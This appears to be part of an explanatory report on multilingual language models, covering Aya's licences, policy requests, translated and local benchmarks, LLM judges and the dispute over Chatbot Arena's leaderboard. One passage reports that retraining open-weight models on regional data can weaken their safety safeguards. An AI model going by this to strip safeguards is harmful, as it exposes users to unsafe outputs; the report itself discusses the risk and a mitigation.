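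*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* raises a deeper objection, drawing on the linguist Steven Bird. Projects that aim to cover many languages often treat a language as an object separate from the community that speaks it, so higher scores may do little to meet speakers' needs or give them more control. Aya is less open to this criticism than most projects, since its volunteers could take on leading roles and argued with the organisers about what counts as a separate language. But their influence over the dataset does not by itself let them decide what a company builds with it.

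### How open are the models?

The volunteers' data and the Aya 101 model are both free for commercial use. Aya Expanse has a non-commercial licence, so a Turkish start-up could study the model but would need separate permission to sell a product based on it. A model can also have open weights without open training data. Cohere has not disclosed how much data it used to train Aya Expanse, and Tiny Aya's pretraining text came partly from proprietary sources.

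Licences also affect who can repeat the work. Cohere's terms forbid training other models on its models' output, and the Aya 101 team needed an exception. An independent group using the same method would need its own permission or a different model to generate training data.

Openness also brings a safety problem, because anyone who can retrain a model can weaken its safeguards, even by accident. A Cohere Labs community study examined this risk in May 2026. The Tiny Aya team found that training on regional data made their models better in the region's languages but could make them less safe. They restored much of the safety by merging the regional models with the global model. An outside developer who adapts Tiny Aya to a new language may not know to do this or to test for the problem.

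This is a serious drawback, but keeping the weights closed would stop speakers from adding languages that Cohere leaves out. Releasing safety tests and merging instructions along with the weights seems better.

### What the group asks of governments

Peppin and colleagues call for dataset funding that would cover open safety tests and long-term work by speakers of endangered languages. The Aya project's experience strongly supports this request. Its volunteers contributed on an average of five days each, and the Burmese group had to withdraw. Steady pay should make it easier to recruit more contributors in languages such as Zulu, which had only one.

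Disclosing which languages a model supports, and how well, is probably the easiest of their requests to meet, since a developer that publishes an average across languages already has the result for each one. It would also help people who rely on a model in languages its developer does not claim to support. Peppin and colleagues say many people use models from the French company Mistral this way.

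Pretraining Tiny Aya took 256 high-end Nvidia chips, but training each regional model afterwards took 16 chips for less than a day. A modest public grant could therefore pay for the computing power many groups need to adapt an existing model to their own languages, though not to build one from scratch.

Cohere sells multilingual AI and would benefit from much of this spending, but the requests are sensible. They don't cover licences or how to keep retrained models safe, and both affect how much a community can do with a model once it has the data and chips.

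## Can benchmarks and leaderboards be trusted to show the gap?

Researchers measure the language gap with tests, and most multilingual tests were first written in English. How well a score reflects a model's ability in Hausa or Turkish depends on who wrote the questions, who translated them and who graded the answers.

### Translated tests and local ones

The usual way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English test. A common choice is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Because every language gets the same questions, a lower score in Hausa than in English suggests that the model is weaker in Hausa rather than that the Hausa exam was harder. But the translated questions still reflect an American outlook. In one MMLU subject, the model must make moral judgements by "moral standards in the US", and a faithful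 Hausa translation uses the same standards.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how many MMLU questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They had 200 people label a sample of 2,850 English questions, with at least three people on each, and 28% required such knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. The sample had 50 questions from every subject, regardless of the subject's size, so the overall share in the full test may differ somewhat. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western and 1.1% African.

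The choice of questions affects how models rank. Singh, Romanou and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then on the culture-dependent questions alone. This changed the rank of 5.7 models per language on average, compared with 3.4 when the researchers used only the other questions. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine the original ranking.

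Translation is a separate problem. Global MMLU, the improved version the team released, has professional translations in 14 languages. In 11 more, volunteers corrected some of the machine translations. The remaining 16, including Hausa, Igbo and Chichewa, have only machine translation. No one checked the translations for 8 of the 13 languages the team classes as low-resource.

Machine-translated questions could make the gap look smaller than it is. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh, Romanou and colleagues suspect that the models learned much of their Yoruba from machine translations and so handle that kind of Yoruba better. They compared only one low-resource language this way, but the result is a reason to be cautious about high averages on Global MMLU, such as the 94% for Claude Fable 5.1.

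The alternative to translating a test is to use questions originally written in each language. INCLUDE, for example, has 22,637 questions from local academic and professional exams in 44 languages. A test like this is better for judging whether a model is useful to people who speak a language, because it can show whether the model knows what a student or nurse in their country has to know. Translated tests are better for comparing languages, because local exams differ in difficulty. A model that scores 60% on the Greek exams and 50% on the Turkish ones is not necessarily worse at Turkish.

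### When a model grades the answers

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how well a model writes. Fluent human raters are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

Using a language model to grade other models' answers works fairly well in English, where GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time in the study that introduced the method. In a lower-resourced language, the judge has the same weakness as the models it grades, so it may miss a wrong word or an unnatural sentence and grade the answer too highly. There are also fewer experts who could catch its mistakes.

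Few researchers have studied the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys papers from the main archive of language-technology research. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of these relied on a single judge, and the survey criticises a tendency to trust the grades too much.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five LLM judges on five tasks in 25 languages. They gave each judge the same correct answers in several languages, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. They measured how well each judge's verdicts matched across languages with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, though their detailed results average closer to 0.2. Consistency was worst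 in lower-resourced languages such as Telugu. Despite its multilingual training, Aya Expanse was no better a judge than Qwen 2.5.

These figures make the judges look worse than they are. On the question-answering task, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers, so its verdicts in two languages would match about 85% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.37 on this task corresponds to about 91% agreement. But Fu and Liu used only correct answers and showed them one at a time. Judges often have to choose the better of two imperfect answers, which is probably harder.

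The doubts are greatest where nobody checked the judge, as with GPT-4's safety grades for Aya Safe in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena relies on people's votes instead. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. LMArena, which runs the site and now calls itself Arena, uses these votes to rank the models.

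It could simply count each model's wins, but that would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method also used for rating players in sports and games. Each AI model *i* has a strength π, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If one model has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the first should win 75% of their battles. LMArena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

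The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it assumes that the recorded battles are a fair sample and that conditions stay the same.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, Üstün and 12 co-authors argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) that Chatbot Arena broke these assumptions in ways that favoured a few large companies. They analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

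Cohere had an interest in the result because it competes on the leaderboard, and eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab. They disclose this and say their doubts began when they submitted Aya Expanse and noticed that it appeared in few battles. Cohere's interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but most of the claims concern records that LMArena could correct, and LMArena published a reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

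**Private testing.** Companies could test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta just before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate.

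LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh, Nan and colleagues report only four, all submitted for their own experiments, and say that Cohere had not tested unreleased models there before. The two counts cover different periods, and the paper's count excludes tests on the site's specialised leaderboards, such as the one for images. Even if the policy was open to every developer, it could still mainly help those who knew about it and had many variants to test.

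A company could also publish only its best variant's score. This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good.

Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1,200. Their measured scores will differ by chance because each is based on a limited sample of votes. With 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 10 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the company can expect its top-scoring variant to score about 1,215, a gain of 15 points from luck. With 27 variants, the expected gain is about 20 points.

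Singh, Nan and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that handles images. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena's stronger objection is about the size of the effect. The paper's simulations put the gain at 50 to 100 points, but this depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. This fits the arithmetic much better, but even a temporary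 gain matters if it comes at launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

Choosing the best of several variants is not a statistical error if they really differ, and LMArena considers it a good use of the site. But users' votes may reward a pleasing style as well as ability. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an LMArena statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

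LMArena samples some models more often than others. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The two sides also disagreed about what share of battles open models get. LMArena says 40.9% and accuses the paper of claiming 8.8%. Their figures are closer than this suggests, because Singh, Nan and colleagues give about 9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, nearly 39% in total.

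**Access to data.** A company whose models appear in more battles also gets more user requests to learn from. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much the data helps, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Chatbot Arena. As that share increased, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, which suggests that the models had adapted to the leaderboard without becoming generally more capable. LMArena objected that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 requests graded by an LLM judge, so it does not show that real visitors would have preferred the retrained models. The objection is fair because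 the experiment did not measure performance on the real leaderboard, though it makes an advantage there likely.

**Model removal.** LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference. A removed model keeps a score based on old requests, even if visitors now ask for different things. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking. This shows that removal can distort scores, but not how much it distorted LMArena's. LMArena did not contest this point and promised to mark retired models.

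### What LMArena changed

LMArena adopted some of the paper's recommendations, but not the two that would do most to prevent companies from selecting their best scores.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | No. Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
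| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in battles more fairly | Partly. Sampling is "typically uniform", with exceptions |
| List all removed models | Yes, since June 2025 |

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began giving less weight in July 2025 to battles between models that appear often. This helps with unequal sampling but not with withheld scores. Since September 2025, the site has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. That addresses much of the problem in the ten-variant example, provided people notice the label.

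Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a rule for models that appear on the site shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The rule addresses the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused.

Arena seems to have become less open with its data. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to share only "a fraction" of the data it collects.

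### What this has to do with language

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is not mainly about language, but it cites the growing share of non-English requests as evidence that conditions on LMArena change. That share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The paper names only the languages that have their own leaderboards and groups the rest as "other". It also says that a model tuned for many languages might rise in the rankings as non-English requests become more common, but only if LMArena keeps it in the battles.

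Linking the paper to the language gap is therefore an inference, not Üstün's own argument. A single score can hide which people a model serves well. The overall ranking reflects whoever visits the site, so a company can climb it by improving its model in English and Russian while it stays poor in Hausa. Private testing could make this worse, because a company that picks its variant by overall score will pick the one that suits the largest groups of visitors.

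### Aya Expanse's own scores

Üstün co-led the report on Aya Expanse, and its headline result deserves the same scrutiny. Dang and colleagues report a win rate of up to 76.6% in head-to-head comparisons across 23 languages. They translated the 500 English requests in Arena-Hard into the other 22 languages with Google Translate and had GPT-4o choose the better answer each time.

The 76.6% is for the larger Aya Expanse model against Mixtral 8x22B, which officially supports only 5 of the 23 languages. The results against stronger rivals are much closer:

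| Model | Aya Expanse 32B's win rate against it | Global MMLU, 23 languages | School mathematics, 7 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | – | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.8% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.6% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.6% | 63.1% | 68.1% |

The lead over Gemma 2 is too small to mean much. The test uses the same 500 requests in every language, so the results in different languages are not independent. If the same model usually wins a given request in every language, the margin of error is about 4 points.

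The choice of judge matters even more. When Dang and colleagues tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the win rate of the smaller Aya Expanse model against Gemma 2 9B rose by 9.3 points. To their credit, they reported GPT-4o's less flattering grades instead. But they do not show that GPT-4o's grades match those of human raters on this test, and Fu and Liu found the same version's judgments inconsistent across languages. The concern is smaller than it would be for Zulu, because all 23 languages have plenty of text.

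Other work from Cohere's lab gives good reasons to be careful with the requests too. Singh, Romanou and colleagues warn against relying on tests translated from English, and Singh, Nan and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's visitors tend to be developers who like puzzles and mathematics. Their requests, translated into Persian, may be quite unlike what Persian speakers want from a chatbot. Dang and colleagues did use the local exams in INCLUDE, but only to show that Aya Expanse had improved on Aya 23, not to compare it with rival models.

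Aya Expanse is still a good multilingual model for its size. It leads all four rivals at translation, and only the much larger Llama model beats it at mathematics. But a win rate compares two models in the same language, so it cannot show a gap between languages. Aya Expanse could beat Mixtral easily in Turkish and still write much worse Turkish than English. The later Tiny Aya report is more informative because it shows how far scores vary between languages.
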